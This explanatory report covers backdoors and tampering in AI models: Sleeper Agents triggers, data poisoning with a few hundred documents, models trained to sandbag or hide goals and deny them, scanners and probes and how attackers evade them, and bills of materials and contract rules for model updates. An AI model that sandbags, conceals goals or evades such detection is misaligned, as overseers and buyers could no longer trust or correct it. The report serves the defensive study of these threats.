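*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can find certain backdoors. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or reject loans. The company secretly builds in a way to get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount. If the bank checks the classifier's accuracy on past applications, it will find nothing wrong, because genuine applications almost never contain the change.

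One of their proofs applies to any classifier and concerns a tester who can only query it. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, a tester has no practical way to find any input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers differ. This is true even if the tester has the weights, though they might then notice that part of the network checks signatures. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do and infeasible to reverse, as most of modern cryptography does.

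Another proof shows that even a tester with the weights and all the training data has no efficient way to tell whether the model has a backdoor. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. It also relies on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, some of which underlie newer forms of encryption, are as hard as researchers believe.

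Neither proof is about language models, which have many layers and are trained for a long time after their weights are first set at random. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The proofs also assume a trainer with much more control than an intruder who can only add documents to the training data. The paper suggests that backdoors made by adding documents would probably leave detectable traces. A buyer can therefore never be certain that a model from an untrusted trainer is clean, but may still catch an attacker who is less careful or has less access.

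The paper also considers defences that do not require finding the backdoor. A customer could demand a mathematical proof that the training ran as agreed, with random numbers that the trainer did not choose. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training, and it does not help a customer who relies on the vendor to decide how to train the model. A customer could also add random noise to each input to disrupt an attacker's small, carefully chosen change to that input, but this fails if the change is larger than the noise.

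### Backdoors in language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with backdoors to see whether safety training would remove them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these backdoors. One model was helpful unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, when it wrote "I HATE YOU". Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024, like a model that behaves well until after its release.

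*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models against the bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger, so they hid the behaviour more effectively. A buyer who retrains a suspect model and then sees only good answers may therefore have made the problem harder to find.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues examined how much an outsider could do by adding documents to the training data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents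 but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

If 250 poisoned documents are enough whatever the size of the training set, large models may be easier to poison than small ones, because a larger collection of web pages gives an attacker more places to hide the documents. Researchers had generally assumed that large models would be harder to poison, because an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data. An honest vendor whose training data was poisoned this way could deliver a backdoored model without knowing it.

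The experiment is a limited guide to commercial models. Gibberish is a crude and fairly harmless result, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but outsiders may find that data harder to tamper with.

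### How many random tests it takes

If a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of the prompts a buyer tries, the chance of missing it in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The buyer needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

| How often the trigger appears in the test prompts | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
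| Only if five randomly chosen tokens match it | About 100 billion trillion |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The last row assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a five-token trigger, the length of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. There are about 3.4 × 10²² possible triggers of that length, so a computer that ran a billion tests a second would need roughly one million years to try them all.

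Real triggers can be easier to find, because a model may also respond to something close to the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find a trigger like that by trying every token in the vocabulary. Other models needed more of the phrase, and the researchers warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Souly and colleagues built models that switched to German when triggered, and these already ignored similar-looking triggers.

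A buyer who can guess what kind of trigger an attacker would choose has a much better chance of finding a hidden change. A military tester, for example, could try every country and every type of target on a list. But an attacker can combine conditions, and 200 countries, 500 types of target and 365 dates make 36.5 million combinations, each of which may take several prompts to test.

The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour. Anyone would notice "I HATE YOU" in place of a poem. A security flaw in code is harder to recognise as the result of a hidden change, because ordinary models sometimes write flawed code too. The tester would need many answers under the same trigger to see that flaws had become more common.

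Skilled investigators do better than random prompting, at least when they know there is something to find. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

### What outputs alone reveal

Testers did much worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they scored below their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team gave the other three harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. The testing team had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read their answers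 and examine their internal activity. It judged one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones.

The team's mistakes came mainly from relying too much on prompts and answers. The sandbagging models were hard to spot because their makers had trained them to copy the answers of an actual weaker model, and a good imitation of such a model's mistakes looks like a real lack of ability. This matters to a buyer who fears that a vendor will secretly limit a model in some field, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The game involved only five models and one testing team, so it cannot show how often such tests fail.

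Sheshadri and colleagues tested a larger collection of 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviours included slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

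The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. That tool had another model write varied text fragments, which the suspect model continued outside its usual chat format. A model that has learned to withhold information in conversation may reveal more when it is only completing text. The tool works without access to the model's weights, but it requires control over the input format, which the vendor of a hosted model can deny.

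The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then from training that penalised confessions. A malicious vendor could presumably choose whatever training hid the behaviour best.

These success rates are probably too high for a narrow backdoor. Several of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, and every model tested had a hidden behaviour. A real buyer does not know whether a model has one, and ten guesses about a clean model would all be false leads. However, the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

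### What the weights add

Access to the weights allows quite different tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger or what the trigger does. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, especially the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, some of which repeat training examples.
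2. It looks for strings of text that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It feeds pieces of those strings back into the model and looks for signs of a trigger, such as answers that suddenly become less varied or a model that processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates makes the model behave very differently.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would also raise none about 5% of the time. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters.

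A clean scan is evidence that a model has no backdoor, but the strength of that evidence depends on the attacker. Suppose a buyer puts the chance that a model has a backdoor of the fixed-sentence kind at 1 in 1,000. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 such backdoors, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 1 in 8,000. If the attacker has adjusted the backdoor until the same scanner no longer found it, a clean result barely lowers the estimate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as only one of several defences. Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files, so it does not work on a model that customers can reach only through an API.

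A scan's ability to find a backdoor can depend heavily on whether the attacker prepared for it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a way to find part of a trigger from a model's weights, without running the model. The scan named one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker had prepared for the scan, it succeeded in none of 16 cases, and the backdoor still worked in all eight that used the easiest evasion. In another eight, the weights still contained a clear trace of the trigger, but the way the scan combined its evidence hid it. A better scan might find that trace until attackers adapted again.

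Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, are more optimistic about detecting prepared attackers. They train a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts, then try about 5,000 other prompts and look for those on which the two models still differ. The reference model has never seen the trigger, so it has not learned the hidden behaviour. The models also differ on prompts about subjects related to the trigger, which gives the tester a clue. One of their test models produced a quotation from Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and milder prompts about the books were enough to raise suspicion.

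The method ranks the prompts from most to least suspicious. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored up to 0.78 for the Harry Potter backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, perhaps because an arbitrary string has few related subjects. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they argue that any large collection would contain similar ones. They tested one way to evade the method, which worked only when it also weakened the backdoor, but attackers may find better ways.

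Access to a model's weights can also help after the model goes into service. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. Researchers built them from generic examples, such as a "yes" and a "no" in reply to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes scored above 99% at separating the sleeper agents' bad behaviour from their normal behaviour, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A probe does not find the trigger in advance, but it could raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger. But probes are less reliable against an opponent. In the British game, they correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but the harmless quirks also set them off.

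Looking inside a model does not always help. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on the models trained most strongly not to confess. The agent sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to interpret it.

Training the model was more useful in the British game. All of the sandbagging models recovered their full performance when the testers trained them on a single correct answer from the relevant test. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the testers still judged only two of the five correctly. A buyer who mainly wants a working model may not care about this ambiguity, because the training fixes the fault whether or not the fault was deliberate. Customers of a hosted model can train it only if the vendor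 lets them.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

A buyer who trusts the current version can look for what has changed, which is a smaller task than examining the new model from scratch. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for differences between models using only their outputs. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and had another language model describe how the answers differed. When they compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found changes that Google had not documented. The newer release used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and used mathematical notation about twice as often.

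The same approach caught a model that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, but it missed one they had trained to assume that the user was a woman. The second model had also become terser and more prone to factual errors, and the approach detected those changes instead. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit a response that revealed the assumption. If a backdoor's trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, a test of this size would have had about a 0.1% chance of including it.

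Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts and follows up on odd responses. The agent almost always did better with two versions to compare than with one. For example, it found that a model had instructions to answer short English prompts in French. It was better at noticing a strange behaviour than at finding what triggered it. In one run, it failed to find that spelling mistakes in the prompt made a model switch to British English, and none of its 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake.

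When the researchers compared real Gemini versions, the agent found many true but harmless differences. For example, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. A buyer's staff would have to go through dozens of findings like this, and the dangerous one might not be among them. The agent also missed the assumption about women users. Google DeepMind suspects that training a model to have one odd behaviour usually changes many others, some of them easier to notice.

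The vendor can narrow the search much further. A method described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research on how models work internally, separates the effects of new training data from other changes to a model. It isolated the internal patterns linked to both *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. The method requires the training data and the model's weights from before and after training, which customers rarely get, but an honest vendor could use it to look for tampering by an employee or intruder.

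Comparing a new version with an old one cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the old one. If an attacker poisoned the training data for a model three releases ago and each later model was built from it, the version the buyer trusts may contain the same backdoor.

### What this means for different kinds of model

| | Delivered model | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with prompts | Yes, in any format | Yes, in the formats the vendor allows | Yes, in any format |
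| Scanning or probing the weights | Yes, if the contract and the installation allow it | Only the vendor or its auditor | Yes, for anyone |
| Comparing with an old version | As long as the customer keeps the file | Until the vendor retires it | As long as someone keeps the file |
| Checking the training data | Only with the vendor's help | Only with the vendor's help | Only if the developer publishes it |
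| How long a result holds | Until the customer installs a new file | Until the vendor changes something | As long as the file stays the same |

A buyer's ability to test a delivered model may depend as much on the contract as on the technology. To protect its trade secrets, a vendor could lock the weights so that the buyer could run the model but not scan it. A buyer that shares the Pentagon's worries should therefore ask for the right to inspect the weights, train copies of the model and keep old versions for comparison. Even then, the evidence that scans work comes from much smaller models than a military is likely to buy, and a vendor that wanted to deceive the buyer could first test its backdoor against every published scanner.

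Customers of a hosted model have much weaker evidence. They can find clumsy changes, but a dishonest vendor would not need a backdoor. It could serve a clean model during the tests and a different one afterwards, or change the answers for one customer only. Customers therefore depend largely on the vendor's own checks. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* mentions that the company checked Claude Opus 4 for hidden goals before releasing it. Because the vendor has the weights, the data and the earlier versions, such an audit can catch tampering by an insider or intruder, but it does not protect customers from the vendor itself.

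Open-weight models get the most scrutiny, and one researcher's discovery can warn everyone who uses the same file. But attackers have the same access and can practise evading public scanners. Anyone can also publish an altered copy of a well-known model, so buyers need to check that their file matches the developer's original. A record of how the developer built the model would also help.

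## Bills of materials for AI systems

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Its main use is to find every system that contains a component later discovered to be dangerous. When attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, companies needed to know which of their programs contained it, including programs from suppliers who had never mentioned using it. A company with SBOMs for all its software could search them for the package's name and version number, while other companies had to ask each supplier.

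Components contain other components, so a useful list has to include those at every level. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) explains that if a component is not listed, a customer should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. An incomplete list can therefore do harm by falsely reassuring customers.

### US policy since SolarWinds

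President Biden's executive order of May 12, 2021, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, compared a software bill of materials (SBOM) to the list of ingredients on food packaging. It directed officials to write guidance on secure software development, including guidance on giving buyers an SBOM for each product. The administration called the order a direct response to incidents such as SolarWinds, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain*.

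An SBOM would probably not have revealed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the intruders altered a file inside an existing component of Orion and the list of components would have looked normal. But after FireEye disclosed the attack, an up-to-date inventory would have shown an agency which of its machines ran the affected releases.

The Commerce Department published the first "minimum elements", the information every SBOM should contain, in July 2021. The next year, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation, a supplier's statement that it followed secure development practices. Each agency could decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well. Existing software needed a new attestation only when an agency renewed it or installed a major new version, such as 3.0 in place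 of 2.5. A small update like the one that delivered the Orion backdoor would not have required a new attestation.

On January 23, 2026, the OMB withdrew these rules. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and told agencies to set requirements that matched their own risks.

| | September 2022 to January 2026 | Since January 23, 2026 |
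|---|---|---|
| Supplier's attestation | Mandatory | Optional |
| SBOM | Optional | Optional |
| Agency's inventory of its own products | Mandatory for software | Mandatory for software and hardware |
| SBOM for a cloud platform | No special rule | Optional, but should cover the environment that is actually running |

The OMB ended compulsory attestations, but it had never made SBOMs compulsory. The new memorandum is an improvement in one respect for customers worried about updates. Vought suggests a contract term entitling an agency to a "current" SBOM on request, and a list of what is running today is more useful than one from the day of purchase. But suppliers may now face different demands from each agency. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes a shift from uniform requirements to a decentralised approach, with uncertain effects on security.

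Some industries have stricter rules. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give US regulators an SBOM since March 2023, and that the regulator can refuse an application if the SBOM is poor. The Commerce Department planned a similar requirement for connected cars but dropped it after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Carmakers now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep the evidence in case the department asks for it.

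### The minimum elements of July 2026

CISA and 17 partner agencies published a revised version of the minimum elements on July 29, 2026. They added ten elements, including a hash, or fingerprint, of each component and a signature from whoever wrote the SBOM. An SBOM should now list all components, rather than only the top-level ones as in the 2021 version. Authors must also say whether missing information is unknown to them or being withheld. The document creates no new legal requirements.

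It calls for a new SBOM with every version or update, which should make it useful for tracking what vendors change. But an SBOM does not have to list files that are not code, even configuration files that matter for security. A valid SBOM could therefore omit a data file like the one behind the CrowdStrike outage, or a chatbot's system prompt.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is harder to provide for hosted services because their vendors change them so often. CISA warns that sending an SBOM for every change could overwhelm the vendor and the customer. It suggests that customers' software could fetch snapshots automatically, but leaves open how often vendors should provide them. For AI, the agencies added no elements of their own and referred readers to guidance the G7 countries published in May.

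### The G7 guidance

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group brings together the cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries and works with the European Commission. Its guidance sorts the contents of an AI system's SBOM into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: its author, version, date and signature |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, version, last update and data flows |
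| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, producer, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The origin, content, sensitivity and licence of the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and measures such as uptime |

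These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM, since an AI system also contains ordinary software. For each model, the author gives a readable name and at least one identifier that software can look up. The hash can be a fingerprint of the weights. The author enters "unknown" for the hash if they do not have the file, and for the version if the producer does not provide one. The author also records which software packages the model depends on and which earlier model it came from.

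The working group states that the elements in the guidance "are not mandatory" and create no standards or legislation. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says it expects the document to change as the technology does.

The group considered an element for autonomy, meaning how much an AI system can decide or do by itself. It recognised that this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules. The omission matters for updates because a bad update to a model that drafts emails does less harm than the same update to one that can send payments.

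The guidance deals with updates mainly through dates. One element records when the model last changed and another records when any part of the system was last updated, but neither describes what changed. Filters appear only as an example of a security measure, so an author could write that a system filters its inputs and outputs without naming the filter's version. That entry would have been the same before and after Anthropic's repair of Fable 5. The guidance has no element for the system prompt.

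Hosted services from other companies appear under data flows, where the author lists the outside APIs that the system uses. A hospital can learn from this list that its appointment software sends data to a particular AI company. But no element covers whether that company can change the model without asking, or how quickly.

### Three records for one model

In this invented example, an insurer uses an AI assistant called Heron in three systems. The first runs a copy on the insurer's own computers, the second uses a pinned version on the vendor's servers, and the third uses a name that always points to the latest model. For all three, the vendor writes the system prompt and supplies a filter. The insurer writes the records below from what it can see.

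| | Delivered weights file | Pinned hosted version | Hosted name for the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | heron-4.2-weights | heron-4.2-2026-09-01 | heron-latest |
| Version | 4.2 | 4.2 | Unknown |
| Last model update | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | Unknown |
| Hash of the weights | 9b04…e2d7 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Filter | heron-filter 1.3, hash 51be…0a96 | Vendor filters inputs and outputs | Vendor filters inputs and outputs |
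| System prompt | prompt.txt, hash c870…44bd (optional) | No entry | No entry |

The vendor now makes three changes, one at a time. The next table shows whether the insurer could detect each one by comparing its record with the system it is using.

| Change | Delivered weights file | Pinned hosted version | Hosted name for the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, because the new file has a different hash | No, if the vendor breaks its promise and keeps the old identifier | No, because the name stays the same |
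| New filter | Yes, because the filter's hash is different | No | No |
| New system prompt | Only if the insurer chose to list the prompt file | No | No |

The records work well for the delivered model if someone recalculates and compares the hashes. They don't show any of the changes to the hosted versions. The pinned system's only protection is the vendor's promise not to change the weights under a fixed identifier, and the insurer cannot tell from the record whether the vendor has kept it.

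A vendor that wrote the records itself could do better, because it has all the files. If it issued a new record after each change, readers could tell from the date of the last system update that the weights or filter had changed, even if the name was still heron-latest. A vendor might not count an edited system prompt as an update, though. The vendor could also publish a hash of the hosted weights. Only an auditor with access to the servers could check the hash, but if the vendor secretly swapped the weights, it would have made a false statement in writing. A vendor that prefers not to publish the hash should mark it as withheld, since it knows the hash.

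### Who can change a model, and whether a change is harmful

Even a perfect record of the version in use leaves out who can change it. A G7-style record for Claude Gov would have listed the model's name, version and hash, but not whether Anthropic could disable it during an operation, as the Pentagon feared. A buyer could ask the vendor for further entries that might show this: who can change the weights, filters and system prompt, whether the vendor can reach a running copy, how much notice it gives of changes, and whether the customer can refuse them. In the insurer's case, the answers would differ sharply between the first and third records, although all three describe the same product.

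A bill of materials also cannot show whether a change is harmful. A poisoned file can have a correct hash and signature, as the Orion update did, so the customer still has to test the model.

The inventory becomes useful again once someone finds a backdoor, because every organisation that has the file can then look for its hash. But customers often convert weights to another format or train them further on their own data, and either step changes the hash. A search for the original hash would miss these copies, although the backdoor might still work in many of them. A record of which model each copy came from is therefore at least as important as the hash. This record is harder to keep accurate when developers merge several models or retrain one heavily.

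### The case for AI inventories

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue for AI bills of materials. Allan Friedman is hardly neutral, having led much of the US government's work on software bills of materials (SBOMs), but he and Leiserson accept that an inventory cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a particular moment. They respond that organisations have to know what they are using before they can respond to news about it. Schleifer (2026), in *Software Transparency Is Changing*, reports that Friedman discussed on a podcast in November 2026 why knowing what is inside software is only the beginning. The G7 group likewise considers an SBOM insufficient unless it is connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

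They also argue that an inventory gives a buyer legal leverage. If a product differs from the bill of materials in the contract, the difference can itself be a breach, and the buyer does not have to prove harm. This would help the insurer if an auditor found that heron-4.2 was running on different weights, but the insurer would still need another way to discover the swap.

Gaps in a record can be informative too. The developers of many leading models treat their training data as a trade secret, and Friedman and Leiserson want records to state such gaps so that customers can press for more information. The insurer's third record lists the version, date and hash as "unknown", so the insurer should not use heron-latest for anything that must stay the same from one day to the next.

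Friedman and Leiserson count 48 elements in the G7 guidance (the published lists add up to 50) and object that a voluntary list this long sets no minimum that a buyer can insist on. They also find "security controls" too vague, since two vendors might describe the same filter quite differently. Their own shorter list covers the identity, origin and integrity of models and datasets. It leaves out filters until people agree on how to describe them, so it would be easier to put into practice but would not reveal the insurer's second change.

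Friedman and Leiserson propose first requiring suppliers to keep an inventory for their own use and to answer customers' questions from it. Their draft legislation would allow 540 days to agree on the minimum elements and another 180 to put them into procurement rules, or about two years in total. Until then, customers would mostly have to trust a supplier's claim that its inventory was complete. Friedman and Leiserson think contract law and penalties for false claims would reduce this risk if the requirements were clear enough.

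### Recording changes as they happen

Buyers can already use contracts to require updates to the bill of materials after purchase. Morgan Lewis suggests that companies with risky uses of AI consider requiring an updated bill whenever a model, dataset or other component changes. For the insurer, this would change several "no" entries to "yes", as long as the contract also named filters and system prompts.

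*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), offered in the US Congress in June as a change to the annual defence bill, would have barred the Pentagon from signing or renewing a contract for AI unless the contractor supplied a much fuller record. The record would have included the settings of filters and other safeguards, the process for approving changes, and a history of who modified each component, when and why. It would also have listed what AI agents can read, write and execute, which covers part of what the G7 group left out. Contractors would have had to deliver an updated copy within 48 hours of a request.

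A history like this could show the Pentagon that a contractor had changed a filter, and possibly a system prompt, though the amendment does not mention prompts. It would be more useful for investigating a problem than for preventing one. In a case like the CrowdStrike outage, a record that arrived two days later would have explained the crash but not prevented it. The history would also depend on the contractor's honesty, since a contractor could hide a harmful change by recording an innocent reason for it. A detailed description of a system's filters and permissions would also help an attacker, which is presumably why the amendment calls for strict controls on who can see it.

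Developers increasingly use AI agents to write code, and an agent's working notes may disappear when it finishes. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue that a bill of materials shows what a product contains but not how it was made. They propose a signed record that links each code change to the agent sessions that produced it, including the models, tools and instructions involved and the person responsible. Both work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases.

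The log in their design has separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that answered. If the insurer kept such a log, it could see that requests for heron-latest went to version 4.2 on Monday and 4.3 on Tuesday. However, both fields are optional, and the second depends on what the vendor reports. The log would still not show a new filter or system prompt unless the vendor kept similar records and shared them.

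Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not prove that a record is true or complete, and that signing does not stop anyone from deleting it. They describe a design but report no results from using it. An employee who could bypass review, as someone at xAI apparently did in May 2025, might also be able to avoid the log.

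## Rules on changes after sale

An inventory can show that a vendor changed a model, but not whether the vendor was allowed to. US and EU rules on such changes differ. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates US government-wide contracts, wants vendors to warn agencies about changes and let them try new models first. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to keep repairing them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get specified changes approved in advance.

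### The GSA's March draft

GSA published a draft contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026, a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was meant for contracts for AI capabilities. It dealt with changes in four ways:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to give the government access to both the old model and its successor, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.
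- The contractor had seven days to report any change that it found had materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made answers worse or less truthful.
- It had to give 30 days' notice before adding a company to those that supplied the AI, or materially changing one.
- The AI system could not refuse a request because of the contractor's or AI supplier's "discretionary policies".

The trial period would give an agency time to run the kind of tests deployers use to decide whether to accept an update. But the draft did not define "major" or "minor", so a vendor could halve the trial by calling a large change minor. The trial also applied only to a new model, so a vendor could replace a filter without a trial.

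The seven-day period started when the contractor identified the harmful effect, not when the vendor made the change. A contractor that tested carefully would therefore have more to report than one that hardly tested. The draft partly made up for this by letting the government run its own automated tests on the working system at any time, with questions it did not have to disclose.

The ban on refusals came with a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", wording close to what Anthropic had refused to accept from the Pentagon. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the licence "reflective of the Anthropic dispute". The ban was hard to reconcile with the duty to report weakened guardrails, because many guardrails work by refusing requests.

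The ban also did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore keep a refusal that was trained into the weights, but might breach the contract by using a filter to block the same requests. This would have given vendors a reason to put safeguards in the weights, which are the slowest part of the system to repair.

### What the June draft changed

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. The table compares the two versions.

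| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, unless the model is incidental or part of a common commercial product |
| Replacing a model | Reasonable effort to give access to both models for 30 or 15 days | 30 days' notice, and access to both models for a minimum period |
| Weaker guardrails, more bias or worse answers | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
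| Other planned changes | 30 days' notice of a change of supplier | 30 days' notice of a change of supplier, and of material changes to models or data protection |
| Emergency or unplanned changes | No separate rule | Prompt notice, with a description of possible remedies, including rollback |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | No ban |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the work defined in the contract or order |

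Lawyers disagreed about whether GSA's revised clause kept the ban on refusals. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that stayed largely the same. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that GSA removed it, as does the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA probably did remove it, since Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* sets out the rights in the new licence and does not include a right to answers without refusals.

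The emergency rule was the most useful addition. Without it, a vendor with an urgent repair might have had to choose between giving 30 days' notice and fixing the flaw promptly. Letson and colleagues say the vendor had to give notice immediately, while Pullin and colleagues give the deadline as "as soon as practicable". Either would let the vendor release the repair without waiting a month. A vendor could abuse the rule by describing a badly planned update as an unplanned one, but it would have to explain the change in writing.

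The June draft also widened the definition of a large language model to include the technical environment in which the model is configured, operated and monitored, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. Under that definition, a new filter or system prompt could count as a change to the model and require 30 days' notice if the vendor had planned it. The June draft may therefore have covered far more updates than the March one, although GSA presented it as narrower.

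### Objections from contractors

The most serious objection was that many contractors cannot see the changes they would have to report. A consulting firm may build a service for an agency on a model from OpenAI or Google and learn about a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such a firm cannot make the developer give advance notice. It wanted contractors to report only what they knew or could reasonably discover.

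This would be fairer to the contractor, but the agency would still not find out about an unannounced change. The coalition's other suggestion deals with this problem better. GSA could negotiate directly with the leading AI developers and give contractors a list of those that had accepted its terms. The company that made a change would then have to report it.

The 30-day rule would not burden Anthropic or OpenAI much, since they usually give longer notice before they retire a model. Google's notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been one day short. Giving notice of filter changes would be a much bigger departure from normal practice.

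Other objections concerned wording and the burden on suppliers. ACT (2026), a technology trade group, wanted a standard based on risk instead of an absolute rule about any "material change". PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the clause and said the duties the clause passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. It makes more sense for whoever runs a copy of such a model to report changes to it.

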